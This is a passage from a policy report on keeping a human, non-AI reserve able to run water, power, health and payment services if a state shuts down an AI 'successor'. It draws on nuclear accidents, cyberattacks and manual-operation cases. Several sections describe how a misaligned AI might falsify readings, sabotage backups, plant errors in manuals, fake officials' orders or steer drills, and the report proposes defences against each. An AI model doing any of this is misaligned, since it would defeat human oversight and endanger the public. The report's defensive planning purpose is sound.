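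A presidential commission concluded that the accident at Three Mile Island would have been minor if the operators or their supervisors had left the emergency cooling on early on. It also criticised their training, the procedures and a control room in which more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977, but their reactor was at low power and they found the leak in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors then recommended clearer instructions, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received them.

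The accident is a strong argument against assuming that trained people make a system safer. Officials who shut down a successor AI might repeat the operators' mistake on a much larger scale by misreading the evidence and overriding a system that was working properly.

The NRC responded by limiting when operators could override the emergency pumps. Within about a week, it told similar plants to leave the pumps on for at least 20 minutes, and until the water was 50°F (28°C) below boiling point, unless other pumps had taken over. Plants later rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as water close to boiling, without first working out the cause. This approach would suit a reserve well, since officials who had just lost the successor would often not know why something was going wrong.

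### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. Reactors 1 and 2 also lost battery power, which left their shared control room dark and without instruments.

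Workers took batteries from cars and wired them to the instruments. That evening the gauge for reactor 1 wrongly showed water above the top of the fuel. Later analysis suggests that the fuel was already exposed. Reactor 1 had a cooling system that could run without pumps, but its valves had closed automatically when the power failed, because the designers had wanted to contain a possible leak. Managers believed for hours that the system was still cooling the reactor. A Japanese government inquiry found that none of the operators on duty had ever used it.

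The pressure in the building around reactor 1 rose well above its design limit, and workers had to release it through valves that no longer had power. One team went in and partly opened a valve by hand, but another turned back because of the radiation. Workers then found a portable air compressor and used it to open a second valve, and the pressure fell almost a day after the tsunami. Hydrogen exploded about an hour later.

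Workers had been using fire engines to pump fresh water into the reactor, then switched to seawater. Company officials told the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop because the prime minister's office had not approved the use of seawater, but he secretly continued. The staff's efforts came too late to keep the three cores from melting.

Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres to the south, also flooded, but it kept one outside power line and most of its control-room instruments. About 200 people laid roughly 9 kilometres of heavy cable by hand in little more than a day, and all four reactors reached cold shutdown within four days. Improvisation worked much better there because staff had accurate readings and a source of power.

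Three Mile Island is a reason to restrict operators' freedom, but Fukushima is a reason to give them more, because Yoshida should not have needed to hide what he was doing to keep a reactor cool. Rules can reflect both lessons if they differ before and after the automation is lost. A state could require strong evidence and several people's agreement to switch the successor off, then give local managers wide discretion once it was off.

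### Portable equipment and shared depots

In March 2012, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power and cooling. The industry's response, called FLEX, has three stages. Operators first use equipment built into the plant, such as batteries. They then connect portable pumps and generators stored on site. Finally, they bring in equipment from off site that must be able to keep the fuel cool indefinitely. The NRC turned the main requirements into a permanent rule in 2019.

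For the third stage, plant owners share two depots, in Memphis, Tennessee, and Phoenix, Arizona. Each holds five sets of equipment, one of which may be out for maintenance, and can deliver to any American plant within 24 hours. Standard connectors let a pump or generator from either depot fit any plant. Outside the United States, GE Vernova lists FLEX equipment and a secondary control room among the emergency arrangements for a reactor design under review in Britain.

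Sharing equipment saves money because an earthquake or flood is unlikely to hit many plants at once. Ten sets would not be enough if many of the more than 90 American reactors needed them at once. But a shutdown of the successor would affect every water company and hospital in a country on the same day, so a state would need local stocks for the first few days. It could still use depots for expensive equipment that only a few places would need, and standard connectors would be useful everywhere.

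Plant owners pay for most of this and pass much of the cost on to electricity customers. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities, through fees on owners and applicants. According to the NRC, paperwork for the operator-licensing rules takes 171,299 hours a year, or the work of about 86 full-time employees. That is less than one person per reactor, so record-keeping is a small part of the cost of keeping operators qualified.

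### Comparing an aircraft, a reactor and a state

Reactor operators have to reach a safe state, and pilots have to keep flying until they land. A government has no such endpoint, because people need water and medical care on the day of an AI shutdown and every day after it. This is a little like a reactor after a trip, when the main process has stopped but people still have to keep the cooling going.

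The table compares what each would require. No state has built such a reserve, so the last column is an inference.

| | Aircraft | Nuclear plant | State without its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of manual control | Minutes or hours, until landing | Seconds to stop the reactor, then days or longer to cool it | Weeks, years or permanently |
| Number of people | Usually two pilots | At least four licensed operators on shift at a one-reactor plant, plus emergency teams | Probably many thousands, across all essential services |
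| Legal force | Binding tests, but only advice on everyday hand-flying | Binding rules on licences and emergency equipment, but only guidance on digital backups | No law yet requires a reserve |
| Independence of the backup | Ranges from controls that can land a 737 to an Airbus backup for restarting the computers | Must be unlikely to share the main system's defect, if the risk is significant | Hard to achieve if the successor designs and maintains everything |
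| Who pays | Airlines and their passengers | Plant owners and their customers | Taxpayers |

A state can learn most from how the nuclear industry handles shared defects. The NRC's guidance covers engineering and maintenance tools that could disable both a system and its backup. A reserve whose software and manuals came from the successor would not meet that standard. Licences that depend on recent work, and procedures that staff can follow without a diagnosis, should also work well for a state.

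The reactor trip is a model only for individual machines. A lift can stop at the nearest floor and a train can brake, but a hospital full of patients has no equivalent. Even with machines, engineers would have to consider how stopping one would affect everything connected to it. Closing the cooling valves is a sensible response to a leak, but at Fukushima it removed cooling the reactor needed.

Enforcement is another difference. The NRC can stop a plant from operating if its staff or equipment fall short, so owners have a strong reason to pay for both. Nobody has that power over a government that neglects its reserve.

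Nuclear rules also assume that software fails by accident. The NRC acknowledges that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely a hidden defect is to lead to a common-cause failure. Unlike such a defect, a misaligned successor might wait to act until the operators were out of practice. It might also falsify readings or damage the backup before anyone tried to use it. The faults on the NRC's practice list are ordinary breakdowns, so a state's drills would have to add deliberate interference.

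## What happened when institutions lost their computers and worked by hand?

Institutions that suddenly lost their computers have usually kept going, but more slowly and without some of their services. Ukrainian electricity companies restored power by hand within hours. The aluminium producer Norsk Hydro ran much of its business on paper for weeks, and Ireland's health service treated patients for months while it recovered its systems. They managed largely because somebody still knew an older way of doing the work, and because they only had to hold out until the computers came back. A state that shut down a successor AI after ten or twenty years might have neither advantage.

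The table lists these outages alongside the 2026 suspension of two AI models, the closest example so far of a government shutting down an advanced AI.

| | Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Ireland's health service, 2021 | Two Anthropic models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What users lost | Remote control of at least 27 substations | Most office computers | All national IT systems | Access to both models |
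| For how long | Hours without power, then over two months of restricted running | Three to eight weeks of manual work | Over four months | 19 days |
| What continued | Supply to most of the country | Most production, though one unit stopped for a week | Much urgent care, but not public radiotherapy | Other AI models |
| Who knew the older method | Grid staff | Retired workers and some current staff | Experienced staff | Unknown |
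| Cost | No published estimate found | $71–93 million | €51 million in 2021, excluding staff time | Unknown |
| How it ended | Staff restored power by hand | The company rebuilt from backups | The attackers released the key | Anthropic added a safeguard |

### An attack that also sabotaged the recovery

A misaligned successor might damage the backup as well as the service, as human attackers did to three Ukrainian electricity distributors on 23 December 2015. The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. On the afternoon of the attack, they took over the operators' control software and opened circuit breakers at the substations, cutting off about 225,000 customers.

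The attackers then tried to slow the repair. They wiped computers and overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could no longer close the breakers from the control room. They made thousands of calls to a call centre to overwhelm it. At one or more companies, they also reprogrammed the emergency power supply so that the company's own buildings would lose power too.

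Staff went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, and most customers had it back within several hours. But two months later, the companies were still running their networks under restrictions. SANS and E-ISAC rate the outage as small for Ukraine as a whole, though serious for the companies.

Manual control worked because the attackers had cut the link to the breakers but left the breakers intact, and crews could still operate them by hand on site. If a successor AI had redesigned the substations without hand controls, sending crews would not have helped.

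### Norsk Hydro and its pensioners

In March 2019, ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays, spread through the network of Norsk Hydro, a company with about 170 plants. Early on the 19th, managers shut down more than 23,000 PCs and 3,000 servers to contain it, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). They refused to pay and rebuilt the system from backups.

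Most of Hydro's factories could keep running at first because their machinery did not depend directly on the office network. They soon had trouble, since nobody could see the order books or customer lists. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, Hydro managers describe staff emptying wastepaper baskets to look for customer details that someone might have printed. The plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium was almost unaffected because its sales manager, who distrusted the IT system, printed all the orders every Monday and put them in a ring binder.

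Halvor Molland, Norsk Hydro's head of communications, said some machines were so automated that no current employee had ever run them by hand. Retired workers came back to help. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, describes them as volunteers who knew the old paper system. Norwegian headlines credited the pensioners with saving the company, which Molland thought went too far. Hydro also concluded that it had removed too many buttons from its machines and that it made sense to restore some manual controls.

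Some parts of Hydro coped much better than others. Eight days after the attack, four of its five business areas were producing at normal capacity with manual workarounds, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27*. The fifth, which shapes aluminium into components, was at 70–80%. Its unit that supplies the building trade had restarted only the day before and was at about 20%. Claims Journal (2019) reported that by 5 April that unit had reached about 75%, and the other three units in the same business area averaged about 90%. Engineers were restoring computers at the same time, so these figures do not measure manual work alone.

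Idaho National Laboratory says that Hydro's employees worked manually for about three weeks, while Molland says that most of the group worked without computers for six to eight weeks. Full recovery took more than a year. Briggs, writing for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery, puts the loss at about $71 million. Hydro's managers later put it at more than 800 million kroner, or about $93 million at the exchange rate of the time.

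The attack did not reach Hydro's hydropower stations. Norwegian emergency rules require power companies to keep those systems separate from the rest of their IT, but nobody required the same of an aluminium plant. The comparison suggests that binding rules are more reliable than good intentions, since Lichtervelde had a usable backup only because one manager was sceptical.

### Irish hospitals go back to paper

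Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) provides public health care to about five million people. On 14 May 2021 it discovered a ransomware attack and switched off all its IT systems, according to PwC's official review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). Staff at about 4,000 sites lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones. That day, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services.

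*A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that stopped radiotherapy in all five public centres and interrupted treatment for 513 patients. The staff knew their jobs and the radiation machines were undamaged, but most machines needed each patient's plan from a computer system. The centres could not tell who was in the middle of treatment. They appealed through the national media for patients to call, asked them how many sessions they had had, and searched confidential waste for notes.

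Private hospitals took the emergencies. They could start quickly because the HSE already had an agreement to use their facilities during COVID-19 surges, and officials extended it. The Dublin centres resumed treating their most urgent patients within three working days. In Cork, patients in the same category waited 6 to 17 working days. All five centres had restarted by 30 May, but they were still at half capacity in early June.

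Chemotherapy continued with little disruption because Ireland had not yet introduced electronic prescribing nationally. Elsewhere too, PwC found that the services best able to cope with a long outage were arguably those that still used paper records. The reviewers saw this as a sign of how badly the health service needed to modernise. That is fair for everyday care, but the finding also means that modernising without a fallback would have made the outage worse.

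Where services had already stopped using paper, staff had to learn to use it. For *A resilient workforce*, Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023) held focus groups with 36 people from services the attack had hit. Many of their colleagues had never recorded anything on paper, and more experienced staff trained them. Some clinicians had to reconstruct high-dose radiotherapy treatments from memory. One described working more than 16 hours a day and, months later, still waking at four in the morning in a cold sweat about the decisions they had made. Participants found the outage more stressful than the whole pandemic up to then. In some residential homes, though, staff without computers had more time to sit and talk to people.

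The recovery depended partly on luck. On 20 May the attackers published the key that unscrambled the files, although the HSE had not paid them. PwC thinks that without the key, recovery would probably have taken considerably longer and the HSE would have lost a lot of data. Even with it, engineers had restored only about half the applications by mid-June. By 21 September they had restored all but 12 of 1,087.

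The HSE had emergency plans for pandemics, storms and terrorist attacks, but it had assumed that its own systems would keep working. It had no list of the clinical systems to restore first, so the response teams could not concentrate on the most important ones. Doctors, nurses and midwives received formal legal cover for the emergency a week after it began. Officials can prepare both the list and the legal cover in advance at little cost.

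The outage cost the HSE €37 million in operating expenses and €14 million in capital spending in 2021, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). These figures leave out most of the human effort, and the HSE could not say how much time staff spent keeping paper records and typing them up afterwards. Some data was permanently lost. The HSE first estimated that improving its cyber security would cost almost €657 million over seven years, about 13 times the direct cost of the outage in 2021.

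Other hospitals have discovered during an attack that they depended on computers in ways nobody had considered. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of cases worldwide, describes a French hospital that cancelled operations because it could no longer confirm which instruments were sterile. Staff elsewhere reported that door locks, pagers and the networked fridges that hold blood products had failed. Some of these reports come from social media, so they show what can fail but not how often it does.

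### The US Navy relearns to navigate by the stars

The US Navy gave up the manual skill of celestial navigation and later, without waiting for an outage, decided it wanted the skill back. Celestial navigation means working out a ship's position from the sun and stars with a sextant, an instrument for measuring angles. The Naval Academy dropped its full course in the late 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). Satellite navigation was far more accurate, and young officers also had to learn a complicated electronic charting system. Rear Admiral Michael White, who was in charge of the Navy's training, told LAist that "we don't have infinite training time available".

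The US Navy ended all celestial navigation training in its fleet in 2006. It brought the training back for ships' navigators in 2011 and for Academy students in 2015, because of the growing threat of cyberattacks. A programme for enlisted sailors was due to follow in autumn 2016, according to KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. An instructor quoted there said the Navy had gone about ten years without teaching it. After a gap that short, many officers still serving would have learned it as students.

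The Academy restored very little of the old course. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* reports that students got three hours of lectures and classroom exercises, and quotes an estimate that learning to use a sextant in practice could take a year of classes. GPS is accurate to within yards, while even a skilled navigator with a sextant may be several miles off, an error that matters more near rocks than in mid-ocean.

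Three hours of teaching costs almost nothing, but it introduces students to a skill without making them competent. Its main value may be that it keeps instructors, textbooks and a place in the timetable, which the Navy could expand if it had to. If the Navy counted every student who had taken the course as a working navigator, it would have the kind of fictional fallback that *The AI Resilience Gap* warns about.

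### Offline card payments in Sweden

Swedes use little cash, so a failure of data networks could leave people unable to buy food. Since 1 July 2026, shoppers have had more ways to pay for essential goods by card when shops are offline. The scheme covers disruptions of up to seven days, according to *Offline payments* by the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. Customers need a physical card and their PIN.

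Normally a shop's terminal checks each payment with the bank. Offline, it can approve payments itself, and the chip on the card limits how much the customer can spend before the card next contacts the bank. According to a Riksbank memo, card issuers agreed only to "strive" for a limit that would cover a household's essential purchases for a week. But the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) notes that many companies not covered by the central bank's rules joined voluntarily.

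The scheme's best feature is that customers have little to learn, since they use their usual card and PIN. But people can lose the habit of carrying cash, and shops can stop accepting it. The Riksbank's governor, Erik Thedéen, has therefore urged the public to keep both cards and cash and to use them regularly, Finextra reported.

When people pay offline, banks still have to move the money between accounts once the connection returns. Offline payments would suit the first week of a shutdown, but by the second week a state would need banks that could settle payments without the successor.

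### When two AI models went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. Anthropic withdrew both worldwide on 12 June because it could not single out the foreign nationals whom the US government had barred from using them. Fortune (2026) reported that the order, a Commerce Department export control, covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

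A shared successor could be just as hard to shut off for only some of its users. If one state ordered it to stop serving particular people or places, and engineers couldn't separate them from other users, they might have to shut it off everywhere to comply.

According to Perez, access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block a known method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Engineers had a specific flaw to fix, as they did with the 737 MAX.

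It is unclear how users managed during those 19 days, or whether anyone's work stopped. The European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, said it was assessing the consequences, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The AI policy researcher Helen Toner objected that the order kept allied governments from using the models for cyber defence just when they were supposed to.

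Most people probably coped easily. The public had had Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time to forget how to work without it, and they could turn to other AI models. Organisations that had planned their security work around Mythos 5 may have lost more. Either way, the suspension tested switching to another AI and provides almost no evidence about working without AI at all.

### What made manual work possible

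At Hydro and in Ireland, a fairly small number of experienced people made a large difference. They could do some of the work themselves, and in Ireland they also taught colleagues to keep paper records, quickly enough to be useful. This supports the earlier calculation that even a small core of surviving skill speeds up rebuilding. But paper record-keeping is easy to teach to a nurse who already knows what belongs in the records, while training someone with no medical background to be a nurse would take years.

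Staff also needed equipment they could operate without the lost computers. Ukrainian crews had breakers they could close, and Irish radiologists went back to printing images on film. Without such equipment, skilled staff can be left with nothing to operate, as with Hydro's missing buttons and the radiotherapy machines that could not run without a computer.

Records were at least as important as skill. Hydro's salespeople knew how to fill an order, and Irish radiographers knew how to treat a tumour, but they did not know which orders or which patients. Both groups searched through rubbish for this information. Lichtervelde's ring binder solved the problem cheaply, because a printed list of orders is useful even if it is a few days old. Some hospital systems in Ireland had backups of the previous 7 to 15 days of basic patient data, but these went out of date as the outage continued. A printed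 copy can get an institution started, but staff then have to update it by hand.

Outside organizations whose computers still worked filled many of the remaining gaps. Microsoft's engineers helped Hydro, and the army, private hospitals and specialist security firms helped the HSE.

### Why a shutdown after a handover would be harder

A shutdown of the successor would also affect the institutions that would otherwise help. Irish cancer patients could go to private hospitals because the attack had not reached those hospitals, but if every hospital relied on the same AI, patients would have nowhere to go. A state could not count on its neighbours either, because the successor would serve at least two countries, and each would be short of the same experts and equipment on the same day.

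The retired experts would also be much older, if they were still alive. Hydro's pensioners had run the machines before automation and were still fit enough to return. Someone who retired at 65 when the handover began would be 85 after twenty years. The Navy's ten-year gap is the longest in these cases, and it involved a single subject that any officer could still read about in a textbook.

People could also put work off because they knew the outage would end. Irish hospitals postponed non-urgent appointments, ran weekend clinics to catch up and typed up their paper notes later. In a permanent shutdown, the backlog would keep growing. Staff could not keep working 16-hour days either, and some of the Irish participants already feared that exhausted colleagues would leave the health service.

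These cases may also make manual work look more successful than it usually is. Hydro survived and was proud of its response, so its managers have told the story many times. A small firm that lost its order book and went bankrupt would be much less likely to publish an account.

In other respects, a state could be better prepared than any of these institutions. The three attacks came without warning, whereas a government could plan a shutdown for years and might be able to choose the date. Irish hospitals lost even their email, but a state would be switching off only the successor and could keep using any ordinary software that the successor had not rewritten.

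## What would a state have to keep?

A state should plan its non-AI reserve around services such as water and emergency care, and work back from each to the people and equipment it needs. If planners started from dying skills, they might preserve several well and still have nobody who could run a sewage works. For each service, planners would ask how soon its loss would kill people or do permanent damage, and how much of it has to continue. Delivering that minimum would take people, offline records, equipment, legal powers and a means of communication.

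The closest existing model is advice to infrastructure companies on how to keep working when cut off from every outside network. Australia's cyber security agency published such advice in October 2025, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed in May 2026.

### Which services come first

The times in this table are rough estimates, since they depend on the weather, local stocks and how well people have prepared.

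| Service | When serious harm could begin | Possible minimum service |
|---|---|---|
| Military command | Minutes | Human control of nuclear weapons, and a line to the other state's commanders |
| Emergency care | Minutes to hours | Ambulances, urgent surgery, births and intensive care |
| Electricity | Hours | Supply to hospitals, waterworks and telephone exchanges, with rationing for homes |
| Water and sewage | One to three days | Safe water for drinking, cooking and washing |
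| Payments | Several days | Wages, and purchases of food, fuel and medicine |
| Food distribution | About a week | Staple foods in shops or at distribution points |
| Courts | Days for people in custody, longer for others | Custody hearings, protection orders and challenges to emergency powers |

Planners should not fund services by their order on the list alone. Electricity is third, but most of the other services stop without it. A hospital with three days of generator fuel can run for only three days of a power cut. Courts come last, but without them nobody can challenge a government that uses the emergency to stay in power, and that damage may be very hard to reverse.

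The times are most useful for deciding who must already be on duty when the successor stops. If a town's water tanks hold a day's supply, a crew can take 12 hours to arrive. But grid controllers, ambulance dispatchers and the officers in charge of nuclear weapons have to be at their desks at that moment. Bigger tanks and larger stocks of fuel and food, which need no refresher training, would let a state keep fewer people on permanent duty.

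Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, point out that AI depends on electricity, water and telecommunications, and that those services are coming to depend on AI. A shutdown would free the electricity that the successor's data centres had been using, making the minimum easier to supply. But if all the data centres went off at once, power stations would suddenly be producing far more electricity than was being used, and some might disconnect automatically. Grid controllers would want to switch the data centres off in stages, which they could do in a planned shutdown but perhaps not in a sudden one.

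### How much of each service

No one can check whether a company has kept a promise to "maintain essential services", so the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asks infrastructure companies to identify their critical customers, such as the armed forces and other lifeline services, and to set a target in physical units, such as megawatts of power or gallons of water a day. CISA's advice starts with a similar step, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. PCAST, the US president's council of science advisers, has recommended national goals that would define "minimum viable delivery objectives" for everyday services.

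Suppose a city of a million people normally uses 300 million litres of water a day. Planners might set the minimum at 50 litres a person, plus 10 million litres for hospitals and firefighting. The total, 60 million litres, is a fifth of the normal supply, so the city might need hand controls and trained crews at only two of its ten treatment works. Engineers would have to check that 60 million litres was enough to keep the pipes under pressure, because dirty water can seep in when the pressure drops.

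The minimum also has to rise with time. A hospital can postpone hip replacements for a month, but after a year some of those patients would no longer walk. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets a target of three months in isolation, and CISA's is "weeks to months". A state that shut the successor down permanently would need a second, higher target for the following years, including colleges to train staff and factories to make spare parts.

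### What a waterworks would need

Each of the city's two treatment works would need operators, a chemist, electricians, and drivers to fetch chlorine. The city's paper records would include maps of the pipes and valves, the dose of each chemical, and the addresses of people who use dialysis machines at home. Staff would need pumps they could start by hand. Managers would need the legal power to ration water and to relax some quality rules for a limited time. Everyone would need radios, in case the telephone network had also depended on the successor.

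Under *CI Fortify*, companies should keep tested, offline copies of their processes, settings and firmware (the software built into a machine). They should also decide which spare parts to store, and where, so that staff can reach them quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolation will break business processes, and that staff will probably have to transfer by hand whatever used to pass automatically between networks.

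Some of a plant's dependencies are easy to miss. The Australian Signals Directorate lists shared services that can cause trouble when a company isolates its plant, including the systems that check identities, synchronise clocks and store configuration files. An operator who knows how to run the pumps might still be unable to log in if the server that checks passwords is in the head office.

In a shutdown, companies would also compete for the same contractors, fuel and chemicals. A waterworks could not rely much on a promise of priority deliveries if its diesel supplier had promised the same to forty other customers. They would all need fuel at once, so the government would have to decide in advance who gets it first.

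Offline records would have to cover individuals as well as equipment. Perez proposes giving people a right to keep usable copies of their critical medical and financial records in a "vault" that no AI agent can reach. Such vaults would have helped the Irish radiotherapy centres that had to ask patients how many sessions they had already had. American rules give patients access to their medical records, but nobody has to maintain a separate copy.

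Staff would also need a way to tell whether an order was genuine. Perez argues that an AI should not be able to control the system that authenticates a command to stop it, or to judge whether the command is valid. Orders to the reserve need the same protection, because a misaligned successor might imitate a minister's voice and tell the crews to go home. Sealed paper codes, or a messenger the manager knows, would be slower but harder to fake.

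### How many people

Suppose the whole reserve needs 20,000 specialists and a typical career lasts 25 years. One in 25 leaves each year, so the state needs 800 replacements annually. If a quarter of trainees drop out, nearly 1,070 have to start each year. With a three-year course, there would be almost 3,000 trainees at any time, and some of the specialists would have to spend their working lives teaching them.

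Recruitment has to be steady. If a government stopped it for ten years to save money, the reserve would shrink by 8,000 people, or 40%. A later government could not easily make up the loss by hiring 8,000 at once, because there would be too few teachers and the recruits would all retire together.

Keeping one post filled day and night takes 8,760 hours of work a year. An employee who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks, after holidays, sickness and training, supplies 1,760 of them. Each post therefore needs about five people, so 20,000 specialists could fill 4,000 posts. If a country had 200 large hospitals and each needed 20 posts, the hospitals alone would use up the entire reserve.

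Working 60 hours a week, the same people could fill about 6,000 posts, but the exhaustion of Irish hospital staff suggests that they could not keep this up for long. A better way to cover more posts is to have each specialist direct several less experienced helpers, such as retired workers or soldiers. This would require procedures simple enough for a newcomer to follow.

The specialists also need real work to stay in practice. Under the American shift rule for reactor operators, one round-the-clock post can keep 39 people qualified. A reserve of 20,000 would need about 513 posts that people staff at all times, even while the successor is running. In a shutdown, the reserve would have to expand from those 513 posts to 4,000 within days. The state would have to keep desks, switches and radios ready for the other 3,500 or so.

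### Did the successor shape its own backup?

A reserve with enough people and equipment could still fail if the successor had helped build it. For example, a misaligned successor could write a manual with 300 accurate pages and one wrong emergency instruction. Staff who use the manual every week will catch mistakes in the routine steps, but they may never have had to follow the emergency ones. The state should therefore keep the manuals that people wrote before the handover, and have people write every later change.

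Training raises a similar problem. If the successor teaches one generation of engineers, they may pass its errors on to the next in good faith, and by then the lessons will look like ordinary human expertise. To avoid this, a state would need an unbroken line of teachers who had learned from other people and from old textbooks.

Independent equipment is harder to arrange. *CI Fortify* recommends "known-good" backups, which are copies that engineers have reason to trust. But if the successor had been redesigning a plant for ten years, the last copy that people could vouch for might describe machines that no longer existed, and the current copy would come from the successor, the system under suspicion. The simplest solution is to freeze the design of a few power stations and waterworks, and have people approve and record any change. These plants would become outdated, but they would only have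 to deliver the minimum.

The successor should not choose the drills, because it could pick ones that staff were sure to pass. Officials could instead write a list of possible drills on paper and draw lots. The successor also should not see the detailed results, which would identify the weakest hospital or substation.

The reserve must also be able to start without the successor. After a complete blackout, most power stations can't restart on their own, because their pumps and fans need electricity. Engineers begin with a few stations that have batteries or diesel generators, and use those to start others, one stretch of the grid at a time. If the first stations needed a signal from the successor, skilled staff elsewhere couldn't restore power. The only reliable way to check for this dependence is to disconnect one of the first stations from the successor and try to start it.

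The reserve probably couldn't be completely independent of the successor, because its staff would live in a society that the successor largely ran and would ask it questions like everyone else. Planners could concentrate on keeping it independent where an error would be dangerous and hard to spot, such as in drug doses, the grid's safety settings and the codes for calling people up.

### What a convincing drill measures

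Some AI safety writers have proposed judging an institution by whether it could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. In a drill to test this, observers would record how long staff took to get the service under stable manual control, how much of the minimum service they then delivered, and what mistakes they made. They would also record what share of the staff took part, since a manager can make almost any drill succeed by choosing only the best people.

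The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one or a few may not reveal every dependency. A waterworks tested alone might pass only because the electricity company was working normally that day. Companies should also check throughout the test that the isolation is holding. Observers would have to make sure that the successor was not still helping, for example through a supplier's forecasting software that nobody had thought to switch off.

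A drill can begin with a partial shutdown. The Australian guidance describes a fictional electricity company that cuts its connections in five steps, starting with remote workers' access and ending with complete isolation. The company decides in advance what will trigger each step. A state could practise the early steps often and cheaply, but it would still have to test the last one.

Three days is long enough to test batteries and the first few shifts of staff, but too short to show much about fuel deliveries, spare parts or exhaustion, which would start to matter after a few weeks. A three-month national drill would be very disruptive, but a state could divide the country into 12 regions and have each in turn run its minimum services without the successor for three months, so that every region is tested once every three years. Neighbouring regions could help if something went badly wrong,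 though this would make the test easier than a real shutdown.

A long run of successful drills is weaker evidence than it seems. A reserve with a 26% chance of failing each drill would still have about a 5% chance of passing ten independent drills in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so ten passes cannot rule out a failure rate of one in four with much confidence. For thirty passes in a row, the failure rate that leaves a 5% chance of passing them all is about 10%. Thirty drills would take three decades at one national drill a year, so a state would learn much faster from frequent drills at individual sites, plus an occasional national one to check that the sites can all cope together.

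Hospitals could not let a drill harm patients, so observers would need authority to end it. Staff would know that help was available, which might make them calmer than in a real shutdown. Observers could still record each time somebody wanted to ask the successor for help, and those notes would show which records or skills were missing.

CISA also advises companies to practise replacing systems or switching to manual operation in case isolation fails, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This is good advice for a state too, because the successor might damage a plant before anyone disconnects it.

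### What current rules and proposals leave out

Advice on isolation covers much of what a state would need, but its main purpose is to keep hackers out. A waterworks could cut every outside connection and meet the three-month target while an AI inside the plant still controlled the pumps. For a non-AI reserve, regulators would also have to require the plant to work with that AI off.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued jointly by agencies from seven countries, covers AI in industrial control systems. According to SecurityBuzz's summary, *AI Is Moving Into Operational Technology*, if a model breaks down or its outputs conflict, the process should fall back to a safe state, such as manual control or a frozen setting. A frozen setting may be fine for an hour, but if a waterworks fixed its chemical dose on Monday,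 the dose could be wrong by Tuesday if heavy rain muddied the river.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma, 2026) matches four kinds of human oversight to infrastructure sectors according to task complexity, risk and the severity of consequences. This could help planners decide where to keep human staff in normal times. But supervising an AI is different from doing its work, so a sector with good oversight might still have no reserve of people who can do the work themselves.

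Perez found that neither continuity law nor AI law requires an institution to be able to deliver its service without AI. American rules on health data, the power grid and banking cover emergency operations, incident response and recovery, but a company could apparently satisfy them with a backup that also used AI. Under Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, developers may make a high-risk system robust through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but they may use another method instead.

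An American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), comes a little closer. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it in July 2026, and Congress has not passed it. It would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring large AI developers to be able to move dependent operations to "a backup system or an earlier version", and that earlier version could be an older AI.

Perez's proposal, a legal duty to sustain a minimum service, would fill part of the gap. Separate rules would set the level for each sector, which makes sense because an hour's interruption would inconvenience most banks but can be fatal in intensive care. The proposal does not set how many people each institution should keep or how often they should practise. Without rules on both, a hospital could comply by writing a plan that its staff couldn't carry out.

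Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, offer a way to decide what a government needs without predicting which crisis will happen. They define a capability as an action and a target, such as containing the deployment of an AI, and check each capability against a wide range of scenarios. Raters judge whether it would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others.

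This work is still a pilot. The researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they put little weight on the rankings. They judged that governments would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI needed as many as 12 capabilities at once, so one missing capability could ruin the response. A reserve has the same weakness, since a waterworks with staff, maps and pumps but no chlorine cannot supply safe water.

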